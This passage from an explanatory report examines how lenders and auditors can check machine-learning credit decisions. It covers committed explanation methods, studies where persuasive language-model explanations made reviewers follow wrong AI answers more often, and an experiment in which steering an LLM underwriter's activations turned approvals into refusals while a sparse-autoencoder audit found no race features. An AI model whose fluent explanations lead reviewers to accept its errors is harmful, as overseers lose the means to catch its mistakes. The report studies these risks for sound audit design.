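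Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor can't check the lender's explanations without running the model, and that an auditor who can run it would do better to ignore the explanations and test the model directly.

*ExpProof* (2025) responds directly to Bordt and colleagues by proposing that the lender fix its method in advance. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and explanation settings, which keeps them secret but prevents the lender from changing them later. With each explanation, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that it followed the committed method without revealing the model. The lender then can't choose a different method for each applicant. But it still chooses the original method, and could pick one that tends to leave out factors it would prefer not to mention, so it would be safer for a regulator to specify the method.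 The proof also doesn't show that the method finds the principal reasons for a decision.

Another reply is to have the auditor run the explanation method. The auditor then has to make the choice instead of the lender, and may produce a different list that is also defensible. The range of defensible lists is narrower than Bordt and colleagues imply, though. LIME's poor results on complex credit models are a reason not to use it for refusal letters, and a reference applicant near the approval line better suits the purpose of a letter.

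Bordt and colleagues' argument is much stronger for discrimination audits than for audits of refusal letters. In the card-use example, the auditor loses nothing by ignoring the letters and comparing approval rates. But US law requires the letters to be accurate, so an auditor checking compliance has to test the stated reasons by rerunning the decision.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

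Some lenders have employees review a model's decisions, and European law gives many applicants a right to human review. Review protects applicants only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong, and a fluent explanation could make its errors harder to notice.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with an analysis planned in advance. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A lender that removed all visible inconsistencies from its explanations might therefore remove a useful warning.

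*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared how people used predictions with and without explanations from language models. People who saw only the predictions followed accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones. With explanations, people followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for inaccurate predictions. On average, their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

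Two other studies had different results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), language models' analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on an AI model. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations clearly helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. With a language model's explanation, people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

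The LSAT result may depend on the kind of question. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can follow the explanation and spot a bad step, though people still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes. A loan officer who reads that a delinquency lowered an applicant's score would need to rerun the model to check this. Without doing so, the officer can only judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable. Credit review therefore seems closer to the experiments in which explanations didn't help, though a study of working loan officers would be much better evidence.

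A lender can measure the problem among its own staff by slipping in test cases that pair a wrong decision with a convincing explanation, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also have reviewers record their own view of an application before they see the explanation.

### Reading the activations of financial models

Tools that describe neurons or translate activations only work on neural networks. Many machine-learning credit models are combinations of decision trees, which have no activations. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, so a program can list exactly which branches an applicant's file followed and how much each tree added to her score. With hundreds of trees, the list is complete but too long to read, so lenders use attributions instead.

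Neural networks for tables of data may become more common in lending, since *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that general-purpose ones are competitive at predicting credit risk. Research on their activations has only just begun. One such network, TabPFN, trains on artificial tables and then makes predictions for a new table from the examples in it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) used probes to find intermediate results of TabPFN's calculations in its activations. But probes for a formula's coefficients worked only on the dataset they were fitted to, so an auditor might need new probes for every lender. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) tested which parts of the network cause its predictions and describes itself as the first study to do this for a general table-reading network, but neither study examines a lender's model.

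Activation-reading tools could be more valuable for networks that process customers' transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) presents nuFormer, a network that predicts credit default from sequences of transactions and is already in use in one market. It summarises a customer's history as a row of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the embedding with ordinary inputs. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a similar family of networks trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers, whose uses include credit scoring. An attribution can show that the 40th number in an embedding lowered someone's score, but that number has no name a lender could put in a letter.

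No one seems to have published an attempt to explain nuFormer or PRAGMA by reading their activations. The closest work is *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Russian bank Sber. It used a language model to study raw transaction histories and write programs that compute readable measures, such as the number of transactions in the last 30 days. A small tree-based model then predicted the embedding from these measures. The score was the share of the embedding's variation that the predictions reproduced, much like the score for natural language autoencoders. The language model received the scores and revised its measures over five rounds.

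This method is promising for audits because its explanations are programs that anyone can run and check. But a measure that matches part of an embedding may have no effect on a later credit decision, and the public tests involved predicting customers' age, gender and departure from the bank, not default. Embeddings based only on the timing, type and merchant category of transactions predicted gender with an AUC of 0.888, so a credit network that never receives an applicant's sex could still contain most of that information. Sakhno and colleagues also describe a way to find and suppress such information.

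*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to embeddings of customers' behaviour and uses a language model to name the features. In a first test on 100,000 invented shoppers with 75 known patterns of behaviour, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", the method recovered most of the patterns. An auditor would want to know if a credit network's embedding contained "new parent". But the research concerns recommendations and finding audiences, and it doesn't show which features affect a later decision.

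Tripathy and Buckmann read activations during lending decisions, although their underwriter was a general language model. The average difference between the activations for white and Black names within their pairs of applications grew steadily until the second-last layer, but was still only about 1% of the size of the activations. Adding 40 times this difference to certain middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with white names into refusals. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for refused applicants with Black names rarely produced approvals. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found no features connected with race.

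Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing a model's decisions isn't enough. Their experiment shows that the model contains information about race that can change its decisions. But a push of 40 times the natural difference is far outside normal use, and the matched pairs gave no sign that the information affected ordinary decisions. The failure of the sparse autoencoder may matter more to auditors. An auditor who looked only for a feature labelled "race" would have found nothing and might have concluded that the model had no information about race.

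### A division of labour for a lender

Ordinary code should make every calculation that affects the applicant. It should calculate the score, apply the lender's rules, compute the attribution with a fixed method and reference applicant, and select the reasons. Before the lender sends a refusal letter, the code can rerun the whole decision with the factors stated in the letter improved. If the lender would still refuse the applicant, a person should check whether the letter has left out a principal reason. Code should also regularly compare approval rates and repayment between groups, and search for alternatives to a new model before the lender adopts it.

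A language model can draft the wording, preferably as standard sentences that staff approve in advance. If the law requires a fuller explanation for each applicant, the language model should receive only the selected reasons and their directions, and the lender should check the text before sending it. It can also suggest hypotheses for the lender's model reviewers to test.

The lender has to store enough to repeat the decision later:

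- the applicant's file as it stood that day, and where each entry came from
- the versions of the credit model and the lender's rules
- the explanation method, its settings, the reference applicant and any random seed
- the language model's version and instructions, if it wrote the text
- the letter itself, and any change an employee made to the decision

A lender that buys its model needs a contract that lets it rerun old versions, since it can't store what the vendor keeps. At a US bank, the staff who validate models would normally rerun them. CRA reads the Federal Reserve's new guidance as giving internal auditors the separate job of judging whether those staff are independent and have enough authority to get problems fixed.

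People should decide the questions that no calculation can settle. They have to choose the reference applicant, approve the list of reasons, and decide how much accuracy, if any, the lender will give up for a smaller gap between groups. They should also handle borderline applications and disputes, with the power to overturn the model's decisions and the means to rerun it, because a reviewer who has only the model's explanation can do little more than agree with it.
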